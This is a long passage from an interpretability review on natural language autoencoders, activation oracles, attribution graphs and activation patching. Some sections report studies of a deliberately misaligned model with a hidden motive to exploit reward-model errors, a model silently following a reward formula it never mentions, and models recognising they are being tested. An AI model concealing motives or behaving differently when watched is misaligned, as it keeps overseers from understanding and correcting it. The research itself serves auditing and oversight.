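To isolate the effect of wider input, we have to compare the multilayer NLA with the baseline, and the attention-pooling NLA with the multilayer NLA. These comparisons show improvements on the taboo models, added concepts and historical period, but few clear differences elsewhere.

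### More activations reveal more text

These gains are hard to interpret mainly because of text inversion. An activation usually contains a lot of information about its own token, so a verbalizer that receives 12 neighbouring activations can often recover the 12 tokens.

Bazzani and Mossing found signs of this in their multi-position NLA. Its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, close to the 12 positions it received, compared with 2.8 for the baseline.

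They also measured how much such quotations could help the reconstructor. They trained a separate reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description. It achieved an FVE of 0.64 on new documents, compared with about 0.8 for the multi-position NLA. Quoting the text could therefore account for up to four fifths of the variance that the NLA explained. The NLA's descriptions must have contained something beyond those 12 tokens, but this could have been information about earlier text, such as its topic.

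Bazzani and Mossing do not consider the quoting a major problem for now, because the multi-position NLA did no worse than the baseline on most evaluations. But quotations could have helped on the evaluation that improved, historical period. The judge was Claude Opus 4.8, which can identify a book's period from the text much better than Qwen3-8B can. A longer quotation of old-fashioned prose could let the judge identify the period even if the NLA had found no representation of it. A rule about quotations in the judge's instructions may have limited this effect.

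The attention-pooling NLA improved on the same evaluation. Its extra vector averages over earlier positions, which makes exact quotation harder, but the average could still contain typical words or stylistic features of the period. So this gain could also come from recovering more of the text.

An NLA can rely on the text even when it receives one activation. Another team trained NLAs on activations from Qwen2.5-7B, an older open-weight model. An NLA's description normally has about three paragraphs, and the last one describes the final token and often quotes the words around it. The team trained one NLA on summaries that contained only this last paragraph, and it reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the normal version, despite training for fewer steps. The other paragraphs, where themes or hidden motives would naturally appear, contributed little to the score.

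In a related experiment, the same team began training with summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements, though Claude still tended to quote the end of the text correctly. After reinforcement learning, the resulting NLA achieved an FVE of 0.68, even though only 0.7 per cent of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the normal NLA. The correct quotations may have given the reconstructor enough information, or the false claims may have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learned to decode. In either case, a description could score well even if most of its claims were wrong. These NLAs produced less truthful descriptions than the ones for Claude Opus 4.6, so the percentages may not apply to larger models.

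Training encourages text inversion even more directly in activation oracles, since most of their training examples ask for the tokens before or after an activation. Researchers therefore designed tests in which recovering the nearby text would not help. They gave Qwen3-32B mathematics problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, and collected short phrases that appeared in its reasoning in both cases, such as "That means we only need to". The activations for these identical phrases differed because the model had read different problems. The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact.

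The same researchers also asked an oracle why the model was about to change its line of reasoning. They then edited the earlier reasoning to change the cause, but kept the tokens whose activations the oracle read. In 15 edited cases, the oracle sometimes updated its answer correctly, but each correct update repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. In one example, the model had checked a multiplication with an algebraic identity, and the edit replaced this with a check of the last digit. The oracle's explanation then mentioned the "units digit", a phrase that appeared immediately before the tokens it read.

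Attention had carried that phrase into the activations, so the oracle did read something that was in them. But a researcher could have learned the same thing by reading the transcript.

The oracles sometimes drew on more than nearby text. In a larger test with about 2,300 such changes of direction, around 10 per cent of the oracle's answers were specific and correct. About 5 per cent remained after the researchers discarded those that a language model could also give from the preceding text. Some failures on other tasks may have come from the scoring. When another team tested an oracle on whether a response was sycophantic, its yes-no answers were right only half the time. But it favoured "yes" more strongly for a sycophantic response than for an honest one in 83 per cent of comparisons. The information had affected the oracle, but not enough to overcome its tendency to answer "no".

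Karvonen and colleagues' comparison of single tokens with full sequences includes a test where text inversion offers little help. They taught models invented facts about 100 fictional people, such as a person's favourite food. The prompt contained only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle had to answer questions about that person. The oracle was based on the original model, which had never learned these facts, so even a perfect copy of the prompt would not have told it what Maria Silva liked to eat.

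The oracles did better here when they received the whole sequence instead of only the last token of the name, which is good evidence that additional positions can supply information that isn't in the text. But even with the full sequence, the oracles for the open-weight models answered only about 14 per cent of the open questions correctly. The models' own knowledge of these facts was fragile, since they answered more than 80 per cent of the open questions correctly but were close to guessing on yes-no versions of the same questions.

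To separate the two sources of improvement, a test also has to include a reader that receives the text without the activations.

### Extra input that the reward ignores

Even if a wider verbalizer can read important information elsewhere in the grid, its training may not reward including that information in its explanations. Most of Bazzani and Mossing's wider NLAs took more activations as input but were still trained to reconstruct only one.

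The reward for mentioning a fact depends on how much that fact helps to predict the target. Let $h$ be the target activation, $z$ the existing description and $u$ an additional statement. The best possible reconstructor guesses the average of all activations that fit the words it receives. Adding $u$ then reduces the squared error by

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}[h \mid z, u] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid z] \,\big\rVert^2$$

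A statement's score is the average squared distance between the best guess with the statement and the best guess without it. A statement that doesn't change the best guess scores zero, however important it is for the model's behaviour.

In the small XOR model, suppose a verbalizer reads the last position and $b$'s position after layer 1, but the reconstructor rebuilds only the last position's activation. That activation contains $a$, so a description that states $a$ allows a perfect reconstruction, and adding $b$ earns no further reward. Training therefore doesn't encourage the verbalizer to report $b$, even though it can read both $a$ and $b$ and the output depends on both.

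Real NLAs also have limited room for descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing capped them at 150 tokens, so a sentence about another layer or position leaves less room for details of the target activation. As training continues, details that are more useful for reconstruction can replace information that an auditor would prefer. This may be why the scores for mathematical techniques and historical period fell later in training, but the researchers haven't tested this explanation directly. The decline is also an average over 12 training runs, which included both the baseline and wider NLAs.

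The same reward shapes how the attention-pooling NLA summarises earlier positions. Training adjusts its matrices to retrieve whatever makes the current activation easier to describe for the reconstructor, which could differ from the earlier activation that explains the model's behaviour.

Descriptions can still include some information from outside the target activation. A secret word that is easy to read at layer 12 may leave a weaker trace at layer 24, and mentioning it would then improve the reconstruction a little. The verbalizer can also learn from ordinary text that certain patterns in early layers predict the contents of layer 24, and apply this to the taboo models. This may be why the multilayer NLA improved on them. Descriptions are most likely to omit information that affects the output without passing through the target activation.

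Bazzani and Mossing found no clear advantage in training NLAs to reconstruct five layers together (8, 12, 16, 20 and 24) rather than layer 24 alone. In one version, the reconstructor produced the five activations at five tokens of its own input. In the other, it produced each activation at the matching layer of its own network.

This is evidence against the idea that a single-layer target limited the multilayer NLA, at least on these evaluations. But all five targets were at the same position, and neighbouring layers share much of their content, so a good description of layer 24 may already have included most of what was needed to reconstruct the other four. A target that included earlier positions would test the mismatch more directly. The multiscale NLA comes closest to this because it reconstructs an average over the same positions it reads, though an average can omit a detail that matters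 at only one of them.

Separate targets at many positions would also reward text inversion more. To rebuild 12 neighbouring activations, a verbalizer would have to convey which 12 tokens they came from, and the easiest way to do that is to quote the tokens.

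## Can many single readings be combined into an account of the computation?

An auditor can cover many token positions by applying an ordinary NLA at one position after another and combining the descriptions themselves, without needing an NLA that takes a wider input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited Claude Opus 4.6 this way, which helped them explain why an early version replied to English prompts in Russian.

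The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced that word with "champagne". They began to suspect the training data, and later found examples that paired an English translation of a prompt with a response in the original language. No single description contained this explanation, which the researchers worked out partly from how early in the transcript the references to Russian began.

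### The advantages of reading one activation at a time

Each description from a single-activation NLA belongs to one token, which limits where its content can have come from. An activation before "vodka", for example, can't contain information from that word. A description of an average over the whole prompt wouldn't support this conclusion.

A narrow input also gives the verbalizer less material for its own inferences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this argument about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a researcher asked the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, the model could draw on the whole conversation and might connect clues that it hadn't connected while writing its response. It might also lie. A verbalizer that receives one activation has fewer clues to connect, so if it mentions a test, the activation is more likely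 to have encoded that idea already. The researchers present this argument as speculation.

They also acknowledge that the verbalizer could infer things that the activation doesn't encode, and that nobody can trace a description back to a particular part of the vector. The verbalizer could have made such an inference in their audit of the misaligned Claude Haiku 3.5. They initialised the NLA from the misaligned model, so the verbalizer's weights already contained knowledge of the invented Oxford study. Given an activation that encoded only a recipe with chocolate, the verbalizer might have used that knowledge to add the link to reward models. The NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which counts against this explanation if those NLAs also started from the misaligned model.

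*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that descriptions depend on the activation. It applies NLAs for four ordinary open-weight models, without further training, to versions of those models that conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The verbalizers had never been exposed to these secrets, and the prompts didn't contain them. At positions where all three versions of a model had read the same text, the descriptions named each version's own word 12 to 25 per cent of the time and another version's word at most 2.8 per cent of the time. Since the text and the verbalizer were the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

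The limit on inference applies to each reading separately and weakens when someone combines several readings. If the descriptions of 12 neighbouring tokens each quote a few words, a person who reads all 12 may learn as much of the text as a multi-position NLA would recover, and can then draw conclusions that appear in none of the descriptions. In the two-bit model, an auditor who read $a$ in one place and $b$ in another could work out the XOR whether or not the model had computed it.

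### Repeated claims and hidden motives

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more if it appears in the descriptions of several tokens. To test this, they applied the Opus 4.6 NLA to the last ten tokens of each text. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims from the final token's description and checked them against the text. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens were more likely to be true.

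General claims were also more reliable than specific ones. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA described the subject correctly but named a chronicle the text didn't mention.

Repetition is weaker evidence than it would be if the errors at different tokens were independent. With independent errors, a false claim with a 20 per cent chance of appearing in any one description would appear in all of three descriptions less than 1 per cent of the time. But neighbouring activations share much of their content, and the same verbalizer describes all of them, so a mistake at one token can easily recur at the next. The test also covered only claims about the text, so we can't tell from it whether repeated claims about the model's reasoning are more reliable too.

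An auditor who ignores claims that don't recur can also miss correct ones. In Bazzani and Mossing's taboo models, the secret word was concentrated at the start of the assistant's turn, so such an auditor could have dismissed it.

In the audits of the misaligned Haiku model, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could apply the NLA at many positions. It succeeded only if its report established that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented errors in reward models. Finding the chocolate in the recipes wasn't enough. According to Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with NLAs but no access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of runs. Agents without NLAs succeeded in under 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools.

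This is a large improvement on a difficult task, although the agents with NLAs still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. NLAs mainly helped the agents connect a behaviour to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. When agents could search only the model's pretraining documents, they often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and NLAs gave no added benefit.

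In a typical successful run, the hidden motive appeared in individual descriptions, so the agent didn't have to assemble it from fragments at different positions. The result is good evidence that searching many positions helps, but weaker evidence that many partial readings can be combined into an account of the computation.

### Choosing which positions to read

Reading every position takes a lot of compute. The Claude NLAs generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 4,000-token response would take about two million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every position in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

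To measure evaluation awareness, they therefore read 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. They counted a transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model suspected a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never expressed suspicion in its responses.

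Anthropic reports evaluation awareness on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary Claude.ai conversations. When the researchers made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every one.

The method did worse on the blackmail evaluation, where it found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. If a share $r$ of positions would give a relevant description, the chance that $k$ random readings include at least one of them is approximately

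$$P = 1-(1-r)^k$$

Suppose a response of 4,000 tokens expresses suspicion in one passage of 40 tokens. Then $r$ is 0.01, and 50 readings have only about a 40 per cent chance of including any token from that passage. More readings might not have helped here, because even the descriptions of tokens next to the model's stated suspicion didn't mention it.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, 50 readings would produce a false alarm in about 5 per cent of transcripts. The researchers found awareness in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. They call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary and use the results only to compare evaluations or conditions.

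Torrielli and colleagues looked for a better way to choose positions. They generated descriptions of every token in transcripts from four datasets, about 4.7 million in total. A judge model labelled each description by whether it was about the threat an auditor would be looking for, such as an instruction an attacker had hidden in the input. These labels let the team test whether measurements that take less compute predict which positions will have relevant descriptions.

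They tested 13 signals, all measured in a single run of the target model. Four are based on the model's predictions, such as how improbable the actual token was or how uncertain the model was about the next one. Four are based on attention, such as how much of it goes to the supplied context or how much the heads in a layer differ. The other five are based on the activations themselves, such as an activation's length, its distance from the previous token's activation, or how much of its length comes from a few unusually large components.

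The researchers scored each signal by its AUROC, the probability that a random relevant position ranks above a random irrelevant one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Across 14 combinations of dataset and model, the median score was 0.584 and the highest was 0.796. The best signal came from the activations in 11 combinations and from attention in the other three.

The meaning of a signal also depended on the threat. Relevant positions had high uncertainty in the taboo models, which may have no clear prediction for what to write in place of the forbidden word. They had low uncertainty in the dataset of hidden instructions, because those instructions are fluent text that a model predicts easily. An auditor who assumed the wrong direction would do worse than one who chose positions at random.

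A simple classifier that ignored the model's computation beat the best single signal in 12 of the 14 combinations. It used only a token's place in the conversation, such as whether the token belonged to the user's message, the reply or the chat template. The table gives the classifier's results when the auditor reads 5 per cent of positions. A score of 100 per cent means the auditor finds relevant descriptions in as many transcripts as they would by reading every position.

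| Dataset | Share of positions with relevant descriptions | At least one found, random choice | At least one found, classifier | At least three found, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection (hidden instructions) | 13–25% | 76.1% | 99.5% | 78.5% |
| Taboo models (secret words) | 16–30% | 59.4% | 95.8% | 56.8% |
| Tensor Trust (hijacking attacks) | 68–86% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Liars' Bench (lies) | 1–2% | not reported | 81.3% | not reported |

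Choosing positions at random does fairly well on OpenPromptInjection because relevant descriptions are common. The transcripts average about 140 positions, so an auditor reads about seven positions in each. Since 18 per cent of positions are relevant, the formula above predicts success in 76 per cent of transcripts, which matches the result.

On Tensor Trust, random choice almost always succeeds, but this doesn't show that the descriptions detect attacks. The model is instructed to protect an access code, and the judge can accept a description of the model following that instruction even when there is no attack.

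The last column shows the drawback of looking for repeated claims. The taboo transcripts are so short that 5 per cent is only three to five readings, so nearly all of them would have to be relevant.

An auditor with an unfamiliar model may not be able to use this classifier. It was trained on labelled descriptions of the same threat, and in each dataset the threat appears in a fixed part of the conversation. The judge checked only whether descriptions were relevant, and for the taboo models it was given the secret word. The results show that a few well-chosen positions can reveal a known kind of threat in short transcripts, but an auditor often has a long transcript and no clear idea of what to look for.

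### The tool that returned 492

Even when readings from different positions fit together, they don't show how the model got from one to the next. For example, the rigged calculation tool returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. The system prompt presented the tool's output as hidden from the user, but told the model to report results accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hypothesized from the NLA descriptions that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and later went back to that answer.

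The model could instead have recalculated the sum while writing its reply. Either way, 491 could appear in the descriptions at an early token and again at the answer. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers needed evidence of whether the earlier result influenced the later one.

The attribution graph showed that the model attended more to its early result than to the tool's output, which supports the hypothesis that it reused that result. The graph also contained a feature on the tool's output for a number ending in 92, and the model attended somewhat to that output, so it probably hadn't overlooked the tool's answer.

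The graph showed less about the model's motives. The references to deception appeared only at the answer token, so they deserved less trust under the researchers' rule about repetition. Features for the last digits of a number can't show whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

### How an attribution graph connects positions

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing* how to build an attribution graph for a single prompt. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs using features that are easier to interpret. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, but only around a hundred are active at a typical token.

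When the researchers replaced the MLPs of a small 18-layer model with the transcoder, the model's most likely next token stayed the same for only half of the test prompts. They therefore built a separate version of the modified model for each prompt they studied, adding error terms to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the original MLPs. They also fixed the attention weights, and the factors that rescale the vectors, at their values from the original run. Each version gives exactly the same output as the original model on its prompt.

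With these quantities fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product. If a source feature $s$ has activity $a_s$, its contribution to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

The weight $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum of the effects along all direct routes from $s$ to $t$, including those that pass through attention heads to another token position. A source with activity 3 and weight 0.5 adds 1.5 to the target's input. The target's total input is the sum of all these contributions, including those from the prompt's tokens and the error terms.

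The researchers used this method to find out how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features for writing its first letter in the right place, and these support the output "DAG". An NLA description of the final position might mention the three letters, but the graph also traces each letter back to the word it came from.

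A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove those with little influence on the output. For another acronym, they kept 55 nodes, mostly features. This smaller graph had a completeness score of 0.70, so about 70 per cent of the input to the important nodes came from other nodes in the graph and the rest was unexplained. Keeping 236 nodes raised the score to 0.87.

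The graph describes a substitute for the model, so Ameisen and colleagues checked it against the original model by suppressing features. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. One layer after a change, the substitute responded much as the original did, but the differences grew over later layers. A long chain of connections is therefore less trustworthy than a short one, and the researchers treat the graphs as hypotheses to test.

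### What attribution graphs leave out

Some of the computation remains in the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written with jumbled capital letters. They couldn't find where the refusal began, because almost all the nodes on those tokens were error terms, which have no interpretation and no inputs. An NLA might help here, because it receives the whole activation, including what the features miss.

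A graph also normally contains only active features, although a feature's absence can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model invents an answer about someone, a researcher must find what kept the "can't answer" features inactive. Researchers identified these features by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin".

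Attention is the biggest omission for questions about how positions interact. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which holding the attention weights fixed made the graphs essentially useless. Even in the "DAG" example, the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect this is because the word mainly affected where the model attended.

Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to include this step. Besides breaking attention scores down into pairs of features, they calculate how much each head $h$ contributes to a connection between two features:

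$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^{\top}\,W_O^h\,W_V^h\,v_s\big)\;\alpha_h(p_t,p_s)$$

Here $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the directions of the two features, $p_s$ and $p_t$ are their positions, and $\alpha_h$ is the head's attention weight. The term in brackets measures how well the information the head copies from the source matches the target feature. A researcher can use the result to find the heads responsible for a connection, then examine why those heads attended to the source.

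They applied this to a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "grand" (large). The earlier graph had a connection from features for "small" to features for "large", but didn't show why the meaning was reversed. With the new method, they traced the connection to a limited set of heads whose attention depended on features for "opposite". When they suppressed those features, the model predicted synonyms of "small" instead.

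To do this, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. The drawback is that effects passing through the MLPs are no longer simple sums and may hold only for the prompt in question. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents a later method that looks for the signals that cause attention between two tokens, using a single run of the original model rather than a substitute.

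The extended graphs still don't fully explain why a model attends more to one position than to another. In the tool case, we would want to know why the model attended more strongly to its own result than to the tool's. Kamath and colleagues can break down the attention score of each position separately, but they have no automatic way to find the features that made a competing position receive less attention, so a researcher has to look for them by hand.

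## Does changing one activation change the behaviour as the explanation implies?

An explanation that identifies the cause of a behaviour also implies what should happen if someone changes that cause. If Claude Opus 4.6 ends its couplet with "rabbit" because of a plan stored at the line break, then replacing that plan with a different one should change the ending. Researchers can test this because they can overwrite any cell of the activation grid partway through a run and let the model continue from the altered value.

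### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching needs two prompts of the same length that lead to different answers, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". Researchers call one prompt clean and the other corrupted. They also need a score for the behaviour, such as the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, and save its activations and the score.
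2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, and save the score for the same two words.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one token position and layer with the one saved from the clean run. Everything the model computes from that cell now depends on the clean vector.
4. Calculate how much of the gap between the first two scores the patch has closed.

The result is the restoration fraction, which has the same form as the recovery score in Baherwani and colleagues' filler-token experiment:

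$$R = \frac{\mathrm{patched} - \mathrm{corrupted}}{\mathrm{clean} - \mathrm{corrupted}}$$

As there, 1 means complete restoration, and 0 means that the patch had no effect on the score. In an invented example, the clean score is 4.0 and the corrupted score is −1.0. Patching one activation raises the score to 0.0, and patching a block of activations at several positions and layers raises it to 3.5:

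$$R_{\text{one}} = \frac{0.0 - (-1.0)}{4.0 - (-1.0)} = 0.2 \qquad\quad R_{\text{block}} = \frac{3.5 - (-1.0)}{4.0 - (-1.0)} = 0.9$$

The single activation matters, since it takes the model from being more likely to answer "Rome" to being equally likely to answer "Rome" or "Paris". But an explanation of that activation alone would leave out most of what makes the model answer "Paris".

The fraction is unreliable when the clean and corrupted scores are close. If they differ by only 0.1, a meaningless shift of 0.05 gives an $R$ of 0.5. For this reason, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which applies patching to character counting, keeps only pairs of prompts whose scores differ by more than 0.5. Zhang and Nanda found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) that the score and the corruption method can each change the conclusion.

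Researchers can also patch a corrupted activation into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and the procedure above denoising, in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). Denoising tests whether restoring an activation is enough to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether corrupting it breaks the behaviour. The two can disagree if the text repeats a fact, like the carry in Dalton's written additions, because restoring one copy may be enough but corrupting one may do nothing. The reverse can happen if the answer needs two facts, as in the two-bit model, where corrupting one may break the behaviour but restoring one may do nothing.

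### What a patch can show about an explanation

An $R$ clearly above 0 shows that an activation affects the behaviour. $R$ has to be close to 1 to show that the activation carries the whole effect. Neither result tests a verbalizer's description of the activation, because the patch uses the original vector. To test whether the description captures the part of the activation that affects the behaviour, researchers have to rebuild the activation from the text and patch in the rebuilt version.

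In the invented example, suppose that the rebuilt activation raises the score to −0.25, which gives an $R$ of 0.15. The description then preserves three quarters of the activation's effect, but this accounts for only 15 per cent of the difference between the prompts. It would be a good description of an activation that has a small effect on the score.

| Question | Result in favour of a single-activation explanation | Result against it |
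|---|---|---|
| Does the activation affect the behaviour? | $R$ is clearly above 0, and control patches do less | $R$ is near 0 in both directions |
| Does it carry the whole effect? | $R$ is near 1 for this activation alone, over many pairs of prompts | $R$ is low for this activation but near 1 for a block |
| Does the text capture the part that matters? | the rebuilt activation works about as well as the original, and editing the text changes the behaviour to match | the original activation restores the behaviour but the rebuilt one does not |

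When $R$ is near 1, the behaviour follows the activation, which comes from one prompt, rather than the rest of the input, which comes from another. This is a causal counterpart to the formal definition of sufficiency. It is a more demanding test than injectivity because the later layers must use the information in the activation.

Even a perfect score reflects only what differs between the two prompts. Both of the example prompts ask for a capital city, so patching between them can't reveal where the model represents that request. A high score also doesn't show where the information originated. For instance, restoring the last layer's activation at the last position always restores the answer. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that the cells patching identifies may be places where the model routes or gathers signals.

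### Replacing the rabbit with a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLA's account of the couplet by editing the description of the activation at the line break. They changed every "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor $R_{\text{NLA}}$ then turned both versions of the text, $z$ and $z'$, into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the real activation at that one token:

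$$\Delta = R_{\text{NLA}}(z') - R_{\text{NLA}}(z) \qquad\quad h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}$$

The strength $\alpha$ sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model never ended the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the reported success rate was only about half, and some lines were incoherent, such as one ending in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the edit overrode the rhyme instead of giving the model another way to complete it.

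The researchers suggest three reasons for the partial success. The plan may have its main effect at a different layer from the one the NLA reads, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may have rebuilt it imperfectly. In the first two cases, the description would cover the wrong activation or too few activations, while the third is an error in converting the text back into a vector.

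In a stricter test, they replaced the original activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited text, scaled to the same length. This didn't change Opus 4.6's behaviour. The same replacement consistently made Claude Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse" when they used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning mechanism.

Imperfect reconstruction could explain why Opus 4.6 did not write "mouse", but it doesn't easily explain why the model still wrote "rabbit". A poor copy should have damaged the plan for "rabbit" as well, unless the rebuilt vector still encoded it. The model more likely got the information from somewhere else. It could still attend to "carrot" and "grab it", and to the line break at lower layers, where the patch leaves the keys and values unchanged. This result counts against the idea that the chosen activation carried the whole plan in Opus 4.6.

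Steering may have worked better than replacement because the researchers could choose its strength. At a strength of 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation, which may be much larger than the difference between the two reconstructions. Success at that strength shows that the direction can influence the ending, but not that the amount normally present in the activation determines it.

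The success on Haiku 3.5 is better evidence for a single-activation explanation and suggests that the choice of layer matters. But the two experiments used different models and different NLAs, so we can't attribute the difference in results to the layer alone.

### From reward to penalty

In the couplet experiment, the edited description repeatedly used "mouse", the word the researchers wanted the model to write. Steering might simply have made the model more likely to write that word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran another test in which the edit did not contain the answer.

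Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one. NLA descriptions at the ">" that closed the formula's tag said that even numbers were rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions, averaged the resulting difference vector over five descriptions, and added the average at that token only. They repeated this ten times with new descriptions.

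The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after the researchers added a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The random-vector control shows that the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the activation. The researchers conclude that the NLA had captured a belief that influenced the choice of number.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation is causally connected to the choice but dispute calling it a "belief". The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The vector could have the same effect by changing a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain output, rather than a belief.

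Another problem is that the model gives odd numbers when there is no reward formula. A vector that only weakened the information about the reward, without introducing a penalty, would therefore also produce more odd numbers. Comparing against a random vector can't rule this out, because a random vector doesn't target that information. An edit that deleted the reward from the description would be a better comparison.

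The behaviour also varied with the size of the reward and small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Editing doubt in a small reasoning model

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) made similar edits where a reasoning model starts to check its work. He trained an NLA on layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B and collected 200 correct solutions to mathematics problems. In each solution, he chose two paragraph breaks, one before an ordinary paragraph and one before a paragraph starting with "Wait".

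The last part of an NLA description usually predicts what comes next. Vitenko replaced it with a fixed sentence that predicted either doubt or a continuation of the solution. He added the resulting vector only at that paragraph break, with a strength of 0.25. The table shows how often the next paragraph began by expressing doubt.

| Added at the paragraph break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before "Wait" |
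|---|---|---|
| nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

The two edits worked in opposite directions, as their texts implied, and the random vectors had little effect. The edits used a low strength because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt. A change at one token influenced the next step but usually did not reverse it. After the continuation edit, the model still expressed doubt in about three quarters of the cases where it had been about to write "Wait".

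The experiment provides better evidence about the reconstructor than about the verbalizer's explanations. If the reconstructor has learned which direction corresponds to "Wait, let me double-check", adding that direction could work even if the rest of the description is wrong. Vitenko did not test whether generic sentences written by hand would work without a description of the activation. One description was right that the model had found a contradiction but quoted a sentence that wasn't in the model's reasoning. The NLA's FVE was only 0.304 on reasoning texts, compared with 0.632 on web pages and conversations.

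The same limitation applies to the edits on Claude. To test the original explanation, a researcher would have to patch in the activation rebuilt from the unedited text and check whether the model still behaves as before.

### Rhymes in other models

Patching real activations avoids the reconstructor, so it tests more cleanly whether the line break holds the plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used patching to compare three families of open-weight models. They ran a model on two couplets with different rhymes, copied one activation from the second run into the first, and counted how often the completed line took the second couplet's rhyme. They repeated this at every layer for both the line break and the last word of the first line.

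In Gemma-3-27B, the position that controlled the rhyme changed between early and later layers. Patching the last word was very effective in early layers but much less effective from about layer 30, where patching the line break began to work. At layer 33, patching a single activation at the line break changed the rhyme in 63 per cent of completions. The rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across pairs of couplets, so this activation didn't reliably account for the whole effect.

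Patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer of Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, while patching the last word worked throughout. Yet linear probes could predict the coming rhyme from the line break in all three models. In Qwen and Llama, a verbalizer's report of a rhyme at the line break could therefore be accurate even though the activation there had little effect on the ending the model produced.

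Ma and Rui also found that testing parts of an activation separately can be misleading. In Gemma-3-27B, they replaced the outputs of individual attention heads at the line break, and none of these replacements had a measurable effect. Replacing the outputs of the three heads that attended most strongly to the last word had almost no effect. But replacing those of the top five together changed the rhyme in 46 per cent of completions, about three quarters of the effect of replacing the whole activation.

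Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ruled out a poor choice of layer as the reason for a negative result in a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. He used pairs of poems that were the same up to the last word of the third line, and replaced the line break's activation at every layer at once. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 completed lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could easily produce. The activations at the line break differed between the two poems, but the model seems not to have used that difference to choose the rhyme.

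In another experiment, Jacopin steered Gemma 2 2B at the line break towards a chosen word. In 703 of 720 lines, the word appeared at the start of the line and the rhyme at the end did not change as intended, as in "Around the beach he soon found out." A steered word can therefore appear in the output without being part of a plan. This explanation fits the Opus 4.6 experiment less well, because there the steered word could appear at the end of the line.

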